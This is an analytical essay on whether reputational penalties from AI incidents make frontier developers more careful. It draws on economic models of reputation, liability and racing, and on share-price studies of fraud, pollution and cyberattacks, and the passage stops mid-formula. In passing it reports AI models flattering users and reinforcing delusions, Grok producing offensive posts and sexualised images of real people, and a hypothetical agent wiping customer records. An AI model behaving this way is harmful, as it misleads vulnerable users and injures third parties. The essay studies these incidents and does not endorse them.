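# Whether reputational damage from AI incidents disciplines frontier developers

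## What it would take for reputation to discipline an AI developer

Reputational discipline is the pressure on a company to be careful because people may stop dealing with it after a failure. In AI, the idea applies chiefly to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. The open question is whether reputational damage from an incident is large and lasting enough to make these companies more careful.

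The company's name matters so much because a single model rarely stays in service long enough to build a reputation of its own. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 was retired on 5 August 2026, twelve months after its release, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months. Customers had about two months' warning each time. Successors arrive much faster. Five versions of Opus, from 4.6 to 5.5, have earliest retirement dates running from 5 February to 22 September 2027. Those dates appear to fall a year after each release, which would mean a new Opus about every eight weeks.

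OpenAI keeps some models longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026, but programmers can use the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until January 2027. The company promises at least six months' notice for its ordinary models but may give only two weeks' notice for preview models. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI would remove GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026, eleven months before programmers lose access.

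A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. All nine label their versions, but only two publish a central list of which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently points to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while using it for ten documented releases in turn. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence, and the method covers only what companies make public. The study shows that outsiders cannot check whether the tested model and the working model differ, but it does not measure how often they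 do.

A model's behaviour can change a lot while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen simulated conversations, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and mania, through the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025. They compared the results with a mid-August test that used the same name and the same openings. In August, bad behaviours such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions outweighed good ones by roughly ten to one. In October, good behaviours outweighed bad ones by about as much. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and customers can tell from the word "latest" that the model may change. Still, anyone who had formed a view of the model in August was wrong about it by October.

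People judge the company, and they are partly right to, because the same staff, training methods and commercial incentives carry over from one model to the next, with measurable results. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 economic games. The developer's identity was a better predictor of how often a model cooperated than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, Anthropic's four most capable models all cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) ranked five developers on fourteen kinds of faulty response, such as flattery and overconfidence, and found a similar order for each. Kendall's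 W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.53. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer also tend to prioritise similar values, with exceptions for business effectiveness, personal wellbeing and social equity.

A developer's name is a much poorer guide to its next model in particular. In Affonso's games, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over four generations. Size explains some of the OpenAI figure, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Bosnjakovic found about as much variation among one developer's models as among developers, and Meta ranked last largely because of one small model. Games and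 multiple-choice passages are also quite different from accidents, and neither study measured how well a developer's last incident predicts its next one.

Customers may have little besides reputation to judge an AI developer by. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that buyers can see the reputation of a firm or an industry more easily than the quality of one product. Everyday reliability is a partial exception, since public reviewers and error benchmarks cover it fairly well. Rare and severe failures are harder to assess, because a developer may retire a model before anyone has seen it fail badly.

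### Incidents, penalties and discipline

An AI incident is a publicly reported event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or failed visibly. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses a narrower definition that requires actual harm, for instance to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights or property, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, keep that distinction but note that the AI Incident Database, a public database run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, also includes near harms. The wider definition works better for studying reputation because a wrong answer in an advertisement can embarrass the company that made it even if nobody is injured. The event must also be publicly reported, since a serious injury that never becomes public cannot damage a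 company's reputation.

A reputational penalty is what a company loses because others become less willing to deal with it, apart from fines, damages and repair costs. In finance, it means the drop in the present value of expected future cash flows that results from lower sales and more expensive contracts, according to a University of Washington account of research by Karpoff on companies that falsified their books. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the penalty includes cancelled subscriptions and the higher salaries that recruits now demand, but not the settlement with the injured person or the engineers' overtime. These losses can be hard to separate in practice, but the distinction matters because a company that changes course under threat of a fine is responding to the regulator, whatever has happened to its reputation.

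A counterparty is anyone who deals with the company and can withdraw, such as a user, business customer, investor, employee or app store. Many of the people AI systems harm are not counterparties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of intimate images made without the consent of the person shown. The victim may never have bought anything from the developer. The report treats this third-party harm as a market failure because the price of developing the product leaves out part of the harm to society.

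Discipline is a change in conduct, caused by an actual or feared penalty, that lowers the risk of further harm. Research on banks shows why the definition needs to be this strict. *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2000) divides market discipline into monitoring, in which investors correctly assess a firm's condition, and influence, in which their assessment changes what managers do. The paper found substantial existing evidence of monitoring but little of influence, and that little concerned only shareholders and rare events such as a change of management. By the same reasoning, a fall in an AI company's share price shows that investors noticed something, but does not yet show whether the company will develop its next model differently.

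It is also hard to tell whether criticism caused a developer to change. If a developer is criticized because its chatbot flatters users, and its next chatbot flatters them less, the criticism may have worked, or training methods may simply have improved. A before-and-after comparison at one company cannot separate these explanations. Bosnjakovic found that newer models at four developers were less prone to flattery and undue deference than their predecessors, which could reflect better training or a shared fear of the same bad press.

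The prospect of a penalty can deter carelessness before any incident, when a developer tests for longer or holds a model back because it expects carelessness to cost more than it saves. A penalty can also lead to correction after an incident, when the developer repairs the fault or changes the process that let it through. Correction is easier to study because researchers can date it from the incident. Successful deterrence leaves no incident to study, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as company filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes filings that warn investors that problems with AI "may result in reputational harm and increased liability exposure". Companies evidently foresee the loss, but such warnings also help protect them in shareholder lawsuits, and a company can publish one without spending anything on prevention.

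Some changes protect a company's reputation without making its products safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how insurers and their clients, when they want to limit liability, sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers. They then keep the findings of an investigation secret because they might serve as evidence of negligence, which prevents other firms from learning from them. This evidence comes from cyber insurance, and applying it to AI is a forecast, though a reasonable one. Contract terms can have a similar effect. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage it. Whatever the motive, such terms reduce the number of faults that outsiders find without reducing the number that exist.

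Switching off a faulty feature is an intermediate case. It stops the harm while the feature is off, but whether it is more than a pause depends on what the developer does before switching the feature back on, which outsiders often cannot see.

### The five conditions

For an incident to discipline the developer behind it, five things have to happen.

1. People see the incident. This fails if, say, an AI agent wipes a business customer's records and the two companies settle in private.

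2. People blame the developer. This fails when a bank runs its help desk on a developer's model under the bank's own brand, and angry customers blame the bank.

3. Counterparties withdraw. This fails when the injured person is a stranger to the company, with no subscription to cancel and no shares to sell.

4. The loss is large and lasting. This fails when users leave in the week of the scandal and return two months later for a better model.

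5. The developer responds by reducing risk. This fails when the company hires a larger press office and trains the next model exactly as it trained the last.

Blame can also spread to the whole industry. An industry has a collective reputation when one company's failure lowers trust in every company in it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that a careless firm then benefits from its competitors' precautions, and each firm has less reason to pay for its own. The second condition therefore requires that people blame this developer in particular and think worse of it than of its rivals.

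Reputation disciplines a developer only if all five conditions hold. If each held in 70 per cent of incidents, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 17 per cent (0.7^5). The 70 per cent figure is invented, and independence is unrealistic because an event that shocks millions of people is more likely to be seen, blamed and punished all at once. The example still shows that the mechanism can fail most of the time even if no single condition is especially weak.

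For deterrence to work, the developer only has to believe that the first four conditions would hold, and take more care as a result. That belief may be wrong in either direction. A company that overestimates how long the public will remember an incident will be more careful than its real losses would justify. A company that has watched a rival recover from a scandal within weeks may conclude that extra care is not worthwhile.

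### Main episodes, 2023 to 2026

- February 2023: Google's chatbot Bard makes a factual error in a promotional demonstration.
- February 2024: Google pauses the generation of images of people in Gemini, Bard's successor.
- May and July 2025: Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has two outbursts of offensive posts.
- From December 2025: Grok produces sexualised images of real people.
- February 2026: OpenAI faces a backlash over its contract with the Pentagon.
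- Summer 2026: A series of AI incidents at OpenAI becomes public.

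## Economic models of when a damaged reputation deters carelessness

Economists worked out the main conditions for reputational discipline in the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary consumer goods. Their models start with a buyer who cannot judge quality before paying and a seller who could save money by lowering it. An AI developer's customers are in much the same position regarding rare, severe failures.

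### The premium that keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. They assumed that managers care only about money, but also that customers share everything they learn at no cost. The second assumption favours reputation, because a seller who cheats one buyer loses all of them in the next period.

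Even then, cheating is profitable in a perfectly competitive market. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the good product, so an honest seller earns no surplus and loses nothing when customers leave. It does better by selling a shoddy product at the full price for one period and then closing. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay more than the shoddy product is worth, so nobody makes the good one, even if buyers would gladly pay what it costs to make.

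Customers can keep a seller honest by paying more than the good product costs to make. Klein and Leffler compare this extra payment to "protection money". It gives an honest seller a surplus in every period, and the seller stays honest as long as the present value of that surplus exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

The premium need not make sellers rich, because it attracts new firms that compete by spending on things that would be worthless without customers, such as a logo, advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral, because a firm that cheats loses it. By the same logic, money spent on training a model would count as collateral if nobody else would buy the model. A data centre would count for much less, since another company could use it.

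Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the size of the premium in a working paper that became a journal article in 1983. Suppose that a careful product costs C to make, a careless one costs c, the price is P and the discount rate per period is r. A seller who is always careful earns P − C in every period, which has a present value of (P − C)(1 + r)/r. A seller who cheats once and leaves earns P − c. Care is at least as profitable when

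P ≥ C + r(C − c)

Competition from new entrants keeps the price from rising above the minimum needed to deter carelessness. In an invented example where the careful product costs $100 to make, the careless one costs $60 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, that minimum is $104. At that price, staying careful for ever is worth $44, the same as cheating once.

A premium of $4 is enough only because buyers discover the cheating after one period. If they need five periods, Shapiro's formula gives a premium of about $24. If they have a one-in-ten chance of noticing poor quality in any period, it gives $40. Shapiro mentions safety features as a kind of quality that buyers may struggle to judge even after the purchase. Reputation is therefore an expensive way to secure the kind of quality that matters most in a serious AI incident.

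Legal minimum standards reduce the premium needed to deter cheating. If the law bans products worse than one that costs $80 to make, a firm saves $20 by cheating instead of $40, and the premium in the first example falls from $4 to $2. Regulation and reputation therefore support each other in this model.

Reputation also deters carelessness only if the seller expects to stay in business. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no price premium can keep it honest in its last period. Customers then refuse to pay extra in that period, so the firm has no future premium to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain closing date does not have this effect. If a separate company sold each AI model and closed on the model's announced retirement date, reputation could do little to discipline it. Reputation can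 discipline a developer only because the developer expects to sell the next model too.

### How large and lasting the loss must be

The same reasoning gives a test for a single decision. Suppose a developer can save an amount S by skipping some safety work. Let q be the chance that this leads to an incident that people see and blame on the developer. Let M be its yearly margin, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving customers, and L the share of that margin it then loses for good. The yearly loss is L × M. A loss that recurs every year for ever has a present value of the yearly amount divided by the discount rate r. Multiplying by q gives the expected loss, so care pays when

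q × L × M / r ≥ S

The first two of the five conditions, that people see the incident and blame the developer, determine q. The next two, that counterparties withdraw and that the loss is large and lasting, determine L. The fifth condition does not follow automatically, because hiding incidents also lowers q.

In an invented example, carelessness saves $200 million, the yearly margin is $1 billion, the discount rate is 10 per cent and the chance of being caught and blamed is one half. A permanent loss of 4 per cent of margin is then enough to make care worthwhile. It costs $40 million a year, which has a present value of $400 million, and half of that is $200 million. The necessary loss changes a good deal with the other figures:

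| Change to the example | Permanent loss of margin needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Chance of being caught and blamed falls to 0.1 | 20% |
| Discount rate rises to 30% | 12% |
| Saving from carelessness rises to $1 billion | 20% |

A company might use a discount rate as high as 30 per cent if it doubts that it will still be a leading developer in a few years.

How long the loss lasts matters even more. If every customer leaves for one quarter and then returns, the developer loses $250 million of margin. If the chance of that is one half, the expected loss is $125 million, and carelessness is still profitable. To deter the developer, a total loss of customers would have to last about five months, and a 10 per cent loss more than five years. Permanently losing a small share of business customers can therefore matter more than a week of heavy cancellations.

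Publicity from an incident can also bring in users. If this raises margin, L is negative and so is the left side of the inequality, so reputation gives no reason for care however little carelessness saves. If the incident in the example permanently raised margin by 2 per cent, it would add $100 million to the expected value of carelessness, on top of the $200 million saved. This is not purely hypothetical, since Grok gained users amid its scandals. But L measures margin, not the number of users, and a million new users on free accounts may not make up for one lost corporate contract.

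### Whether real losses are large enough

Some companies have lost far more than 4 per cent of their sales after a safety scandal. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, collected examples to show that market forces often give manufacturers good reason to be careful. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90 per cent in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 per cent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules.

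Tylenol's market share had recovered to 24 per cent by late December of the same year, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons for free Tylenol. Most of the initial loss was temporary, but the remaining gap, almost a third of the original share, would have been a very large penalty had it lasted. The new packaging is also a good example of correction, since it made the product safer as well as reassuring customers.

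Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability, the right of injured customers to sue the manufacturer, often adds too little safety to justify its cost. Studies of cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine had found no measurable safety gain from liability, and for each dollar that reached victims, the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal expenses. They think liability is least likely to be worth its cost for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch these products closely and large firms have more sales to lose. A popular chatbot seems to be such a product. However, they expect customers to react weakly when harm is small, rare, concealed, slow to appear or hard to trace to the product, and many harms from AI fit that description.

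Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that Polinsky and Shavell's evidence was far too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. Polinsky and Shavell demanded statistical proof that lawsuits improve safety but accepted a few anecdotes about markets. Markets also react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. The sources of pressure also affect one another. A lawsuit can uncover a story that newspapers then print, and news coverage can lead to more lawsuits and to regulation.

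The objection about anecdotes is a good one. The examples all involve products whose sales fell, so they cannot show how many dangerous products kept their customers. Goldberg and Zipursky also have only limited evidence. They cite a 1983 study by Eads and Reuter, based on interviews with executives of large firms, which found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or concern for reputation did, but that the lessons firms drew from lawsuits were often unclear. Neither side establishes how much care reputation alone would produce. For AI, the link between lawsuits and publicity is probably the most useful part of the exchange. If court cases reveal hidden incidents, they raise q, and part of the reputational penalty depends on the legal system.

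Polinsky and Shavell also cite Audi, whose yearly sales in the United States fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 23,000 in 1988 because people feared that the cars accelerated by themselves. A government study later found that the drivers were at fault. Polinsky and Shavell reasonably take the fall in sales as evidence that beliefs about safety drive demand. But a penalty that falls equally on careful and careless companies gives nobody a reason to be careful. Strictly speaking, q should therefore be the *extra* chance of blame that carelessness brings. If a careful developer has a 40 per cent chance of a scandal and a careless one has a 50 per cent chance, q is 0.1, and the necessary loss in the example rises from 4 to 20 per cent.

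### Harm to strangers and harm beyond a company's means

Polinsky and Shavell limit their argument to customers. They see a stronger case for legal liability when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or people living near a chemical factory that explodes. Harm to strangers leaves L in the inequality close to zero unless customers, employees or investors withdraw on the victims' behalf. They sometimes do, but the penalty then depends on how much they sympathise with the victims, which may have little to do with the size of the harm.

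Catastrophes create a further difficulty even if everyone wants to punish the company, because it may be "judgment proof," meaning unable to pay the full damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, since they cannot lose more than they have. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Such companies may take too little care, and may also take on activities they would avoid if they had to bear the whole loss.

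Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $50 million precaution would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But a developer worth $10 billion would save only $10 million in expected losses, so it would not pay for the precaution on financial grounds alone.

Shavell wrote about legal damages, but the same limit applies to reputation. A company cannot lose more than all its customers, so L cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the earlier example, the expected reputational penalty cannot exceed $5 billion (0.5 × $1 billion / 0.1), whether the incident harms a thousand people or a hundred million. Damages and lost sales also come out of the same total, because a company bankrupted by damages has no future sales to lose.

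Courts can reduce this problem with a negligence rule, under which a company that took proper care owes nothing. Taking care then removes the company's whole liability as well as making an accident less likely, so Shavell finds that some companies will take proper care even though they couldn't pay for all the harm an accident would cause. Public opinion would encourage care in the same way only if people excused a careful developer after an accident, and the Audi case suggests that they may not.

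Insurance is only a partial remedy. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for damages they would never have had to pay themselves, so they may prefer to go without. Governments can make insurance compulsory. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), this tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to weaken it if they cannot. Compulsory insurance might therefore make AI developers less careful if insurers cannot tell whether they tested their models properly.

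### Shared blame

Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm sold them the bad product. They note that when customers don't know, the whole industry loses future sales. Suppose the incident in the example still costs $40 million a year, but spread equally over four developers. The careless developer loses only $10 million a year, an expected loss of $50 million against a saving of $200 million. It will therefore be careless, and its three rivals will pay most of the penalty. Shared blame also gives customers less reason to leave, because a customer who thinks all developers are equally unsafe has no reason to switch.

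*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), a working paper published as an article in 1996, explains how such distrust can last. Buyers in the model can offer a seller either valuable work or inferior work on which cheating would harm the buyer less. They may learn that a particular seller has cheated before. Otherwise they judge the seller by the group's record. Some sellers are always honest and some never are, but the interesting ones are the opportunists, who cheat whenever they benefit from it.

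The same group of people can end up with a good or a bad reputation. If the group's reputation is good, opportunists with a clean record are offered better work, which they could lose by cheating. In the simplest version of the model, they stay honest when the gain from cheating is smaller than the chance of exposure times the discounted difference in value between the better and the inferior work. If the group's reputation is bad, buyers offer the inferior work even to sellers with a clean record. Opportunists then gain nothing by staying honest, so they cheat, which confirms the buyers' suspicion.

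In Tirole's model, one bad episode can make buyers permanently distrust a group of sellers if its members are replaced slowly. Sellers who cheated during the episode have already damaged their reputations, so they keep cheating. Buyers can't tell newcomers from these sellers, so newcomers face years of suspicion however they behave, and they cheat too. Tirole describes the newcomers as suffering from "the original sin of their elders". A brief crackdown on cheating does not restore trust, because buyers remain suspicious after it ends.

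Tirole's theory applies only loosely to frontier developers. He had in mind corrupt officials and the workers inside a firm, and customers can tell OpenAI from Google much more easily than one customs officer from another. The theory is more relevant to rare, severe failures, where outsiders know little about each developer and may have to judge it by the industry. A developer that spent heavily on preventing such failures might then get little credit for it.

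### When being late costs more than being careless

So far S has meant money saved on safety work, but in a race it also includes the value of releasing a product before a rival does. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation works imperfectly because it can reward high quality only after a delay. A developer that releases first may win customers at once, which puts reputation at a disadvantage.

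Suppose two developers face the figures in the example, and extra testing would delay a release by two months. If only one waits, it permanently loses 10 per cent of its margin, worth $1 billion, as customers move to the other. This raises S from $200 million to $1.2 billion, so the permanent reputational loss would have to reach 24 per cent to make care worthwhile.

If the reputational loss is instead 10 per cent, two and a half times what was needed without a race, the expected penalty is $500 million. Rushing is worth $1.2 billion, so each developer still does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If both rush, neither gets ahead. Each saves $200 million on testing but expects to lose $500 million, so both are $300 million worse off than if both had waited. A reputational penalty can therefore be large enough to make both developers regret the outcome without deterring either from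 rushing.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described this problem early on for AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They list market forces, regulation and liability as outside influences on how responsibly companies develop AI. They argue that responsible development may still be a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they all took more care, but each is tempted not to. Greater hostility between companies should make this problem worse, because losing to a rival would then hurt a company more.

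By the same reasoning, companies have a motive to cooperate. In the example, each developer would pay up to $300 million for a reliable agreement that both will wait. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies should be willing to pay more for credible demonstrations that they intend to cooperate, and that the industry could develop stronger self-regulation. They also cite King and Lenox's 2000 study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, as evidence that self-regulation can be difficult.

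## Share-price studies of corporate misconduct, cyberattacks and AI failures

Share prices offer a more systematic test of what a damaged reputation usually costs companies than individual cases of contaminated juice or painkillers. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so if investors expect customers to leave after a scandal, the share price should fall as soon as the news breaks, long before the lost sales appear in the accounts.

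### How an event study works

A share may fall on the day of a scandal for unrelated reasons, such as a market-wide decline. An event study tries to remove these influences by comparing the share's actual return with the return investors could have expected without the news. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) used a standard version of this method to study companies that British regulators had punished.

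They took the 260 trading days that ended two days before each announcement and fitted a straight line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The slope of the line, β, measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market. The intercept, α, is its average return on days when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return R minus the return that the line predicts from the market's return Rm:

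AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

Suppose that α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1 per cent on the day of a scandal, the share should rise by 1.2 per cent. If the share instead falls by 1.8 per cent, its abnormal return is −3 per cent.

Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days, often from the day before the announcement to the day after, to include early leaks and slow reactions. They average these totals across companies and test whether the average could easily be due to chance. To do this, they usually calculate a t-statistic by dividing the average by its standard error, which measures how much such an average would vary from sample to sample. If the news had no effect, the t-statistic would be above about 2 or below about -2 only one time in twenty.

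Share-price changes over a few days reflect how large and lasting investors expect the loss to be. Investors can be wrong, and a window this short cannot show whether customers come back. Longer windows would help, but they also include more price changes caused by unrelated news.

Researchers estimate the reputational penalty by subtracting legal costs from the abnormal fall in market value. If the company in the example is worth $10 billion, an abnormal fall of 3 per cent costs shareholders $300 million. If fines and settlements come to $40 million, the estimated reputational penalty is $260 million.

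This remainder corresponds to the present value of lost margin, L × M / r, in the earlier test of whether taking care is profitable. The developer in that example was also worth $10 billion, so losing $260 million would mean permanently losing 2.6 per cent of its margin, less than the 4 per cent needed to deter it.

The method's weakness is that the remainder includes everything the researcher did not subtract. An investigation takes up managers' time, and the company may have to pay for new controls or give up a profitable activity. None of these costs comes from people refusing to deal with the company. The calculation also assumes that investors estimate the legal costs correctly on average. If they expected a fine of $200 million and the regulator later settled for $40 million, the method would count the $160 million difference as lost reputation.

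### Fraud, mis-selling and pollution

Some of the largest estimates come from accounting fraud. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Shares fell by an average of 25 per cent relative to the market on the day of the first sign of trouble, such as an admission of irregularities or the departure of an auditor. They fell by an average of 14 per cent when an investigation was announced, and by about 7 per cent at each formal step by the regulators. Cases lasted more than four years on average, so Karpoff, Lee and Martin added up the abnormal returns only on days with relevant news. The total loss averaged 38 per cent for the 384 companies with enough data.

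Part of this is a correction rather than a penalty, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. Suppose investors value a company at one and a half times its recorded assets of $100 million, and its managers invent another $10 million of assets. The company's market value rises from $150 million to $165 million, then falls back when the truth comes out, even if nobody minds the dishonesty. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction by multiplying each company's largest write-off during the case by the typical ratio of market value to recorded assets in its industry.

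Correcting the faked value accounted for about a quarter of the loss, and fines and shareholder settlements for about 9 per cent. The remaining two-thirds, $101.5 billion of $152.5 billion, was the estimated loss of reputation, about seven and a half times the legal penalties. For every dollar of value a company had faked, it lost that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

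These estimates may be too low, because about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so their later losses are missing from the data. The estimates may also be too high, because a company that fakes its profits often has a failing business, and a write-off may not capture everything investors have just learned about its prospects. Karpoff and colleagues tried other ways of estimating the correction and reached the same overall conclusion. Even if only half of the remaining loss came from reputational damage, that half would still be almost four times the legal penalties.

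However, reputational damage is unusually likely to discipline companies that commit fraud, because the victims are investors, who set the share price and need honest accounts to do it. People who do no business with the company don't have this power over its share price.

Armour and his co-authors could compare the two situations directly using British cases. American cases reach the public in stages, which makes it hard to tell what investors knew and when. British regulators at the time normally announced nothing until they had finished a case, then published the misconduct and the penalty together. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare in Britain, so the announcement usually disclosed the whole legal cost. From 341 enforcement announcements between 2001 and January 2011, Armour and his co-authors kept 40 that concerned listed companies and were free of leaks and other confusing news.

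In 26 of these cases the company had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for example through weak checks against money laundering. The results, as percentages of the company's market value, were very different:

| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
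| Fines | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Remainder attributed to reputation | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Fines were somewhat heavier for harm to third parties, yet the share price rose slightly. The rise could easily be due to chance, and Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved to hear of nothing worse. After harm to customers or investors, the price did not recover over the next ten trading days. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, or about five times fines and compensation combined.

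The contrast between harm to customers or investors and harm to third parties is clear, but it comes from a small, strictly selected sample. When Armour and colleagues added back cases they had excluded because of leaks or other complications, the sample doubled to 80 and the average share-price fall after harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32 per cent. That fall was no longer statistically significant in a standard t-test, although it was in a rank-based test. The average change after harm to third parties stayed close to zero.

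Half of the 14 cases of third-party harm in the sample were failures to report transactions properly, and another four were breaches of money-laundering rules. Few of these would have had a victim the public could recognise and pity. When an AI system makes sexual images of a real person, there is such a victim, so public anger could be much greater.

Pollution is a better comparison because dead fish and poisoned water are easy to see. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that American companies lost significant market value when they broke environmental law, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. According to an account of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when an allegation was first reported.

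For the 148 violations with documented legal penalties, the penalties averaged 2.26 per cent of the company's value, while share value fell by an average of only 0.62 per cent. Investors had probably priced in some of the cost before the news, or underestimated it, since the gap would otherwise imply, implausibly, that pollution improved the companies' reputations. When the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, an amount they could not distinguish from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages lost more market value, but the type of environmental harm made no clear difference.

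The finding has held up well. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the original data and then with more recent cases. Share prices fell less in the newer data, and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant.

Customers might still see harm to strangers as a risk to themselves. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier working paper, cites an argument that customers may take illegal dumping as a sign that the company's products are also unsafe or of poor quality. A similar reaction seems quite plausible for AI, since a business may reasonably doubt a developer's customer-service model after the same developer's image generator has harmed strangers.

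Armour and his co-authors concluded in a column for VoxEU, an economics website, that because the market punishes harm to third parties so lightly, regulators should punish it much more heavily than harm to customers or investors.

Public anger may hurt share prices somewhat more now than it did in the early pollution cases. Mirova also describes research on sudden bursts of criticism on social media. To study criticism that didn't stem from a physical accident or a legal bill, the researchers excluded any burst within five trading days of an earnings report or a news story about a controversy. Shares fell by 0.29 per cent on the day of a burst, or $29 million for a company worth $10 billion. Bursts about social issues lowered share prices by 0.36 per cent over two days, but those about the environment had no significant effect. Criticism alone can therefore reduce a company's market value,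 though by much less than cheating its investors does.

### Cyberattacks

AI incidents are more like cyberattacks than like fraud or pollution. Both usually involve a technical failure, and in both the company can often share the blame with an outsider who misused its system. If investors punish weak security, they might also punish weak safeguards on a chatbot.

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 attacks on listed American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average company lost $309 million in market value on the day the news appeared and $619 million over three days. Losses were larger when the attack was severe or when influential outlets such as CNN or the *Financial Times* reported it.

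The first cyberattack on a company also cost it more than later ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali think that companies restore confidence after a first attack by changing their policies and managers. Another possible explanation is that investors had already lowered their opinion of the company and learned little from the next attack. If that explanation is right and applies to AI, a developer with a long record of scandals would lose less from another one, even though it may be the developer most in need of discipline.

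They also found that share prices fell further at companies with stronger privacy systems, perhaps because investors had expected more of them. Careful companies presumably suffer fewer breaches, so good security may still be worthwhile overall. But an AI developer that sells itself on safety could likewise face a heavier penalty for the same failure.

Average dollar losses can mislead because a few giant companies dominate them. A 0.1 per cent fall in share price takes about $300 million off the value of a $300 billion company. Percentage losses are easier to compare, but the evidence for them is less certain.

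Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies, also between 2012 and 2022. The average fall over three days was 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, depending on the calculation, which is close to earlier estimates. Most of the calculations gave statistically significant results before any correction, with t-statistics from about −1.9 to −2.6, but none did after correction, when the t-statistics ranged from −0.2 to −1.2.

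The correction barely changes the estimated loss but makes it more uncertain. One reason is that share prices swing more than usual when important news arrives. If researchers judge the fall after a cyberattack against the share's movements in quiet months, they will be too confident that the fall is meaningful. Maréchal and his co-authors therefore measured how much the reactions varied from one incident to another.

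They also allowed for the fact that similar companies tend to move together. If ten software companies fall on the same day, a researcher may have ten observations of one bad day for software and very little evidence about cyberattacks. With n companies and an average correlation of r̄ between the unexplained parts of their returns, the correction divides the t-statistic by

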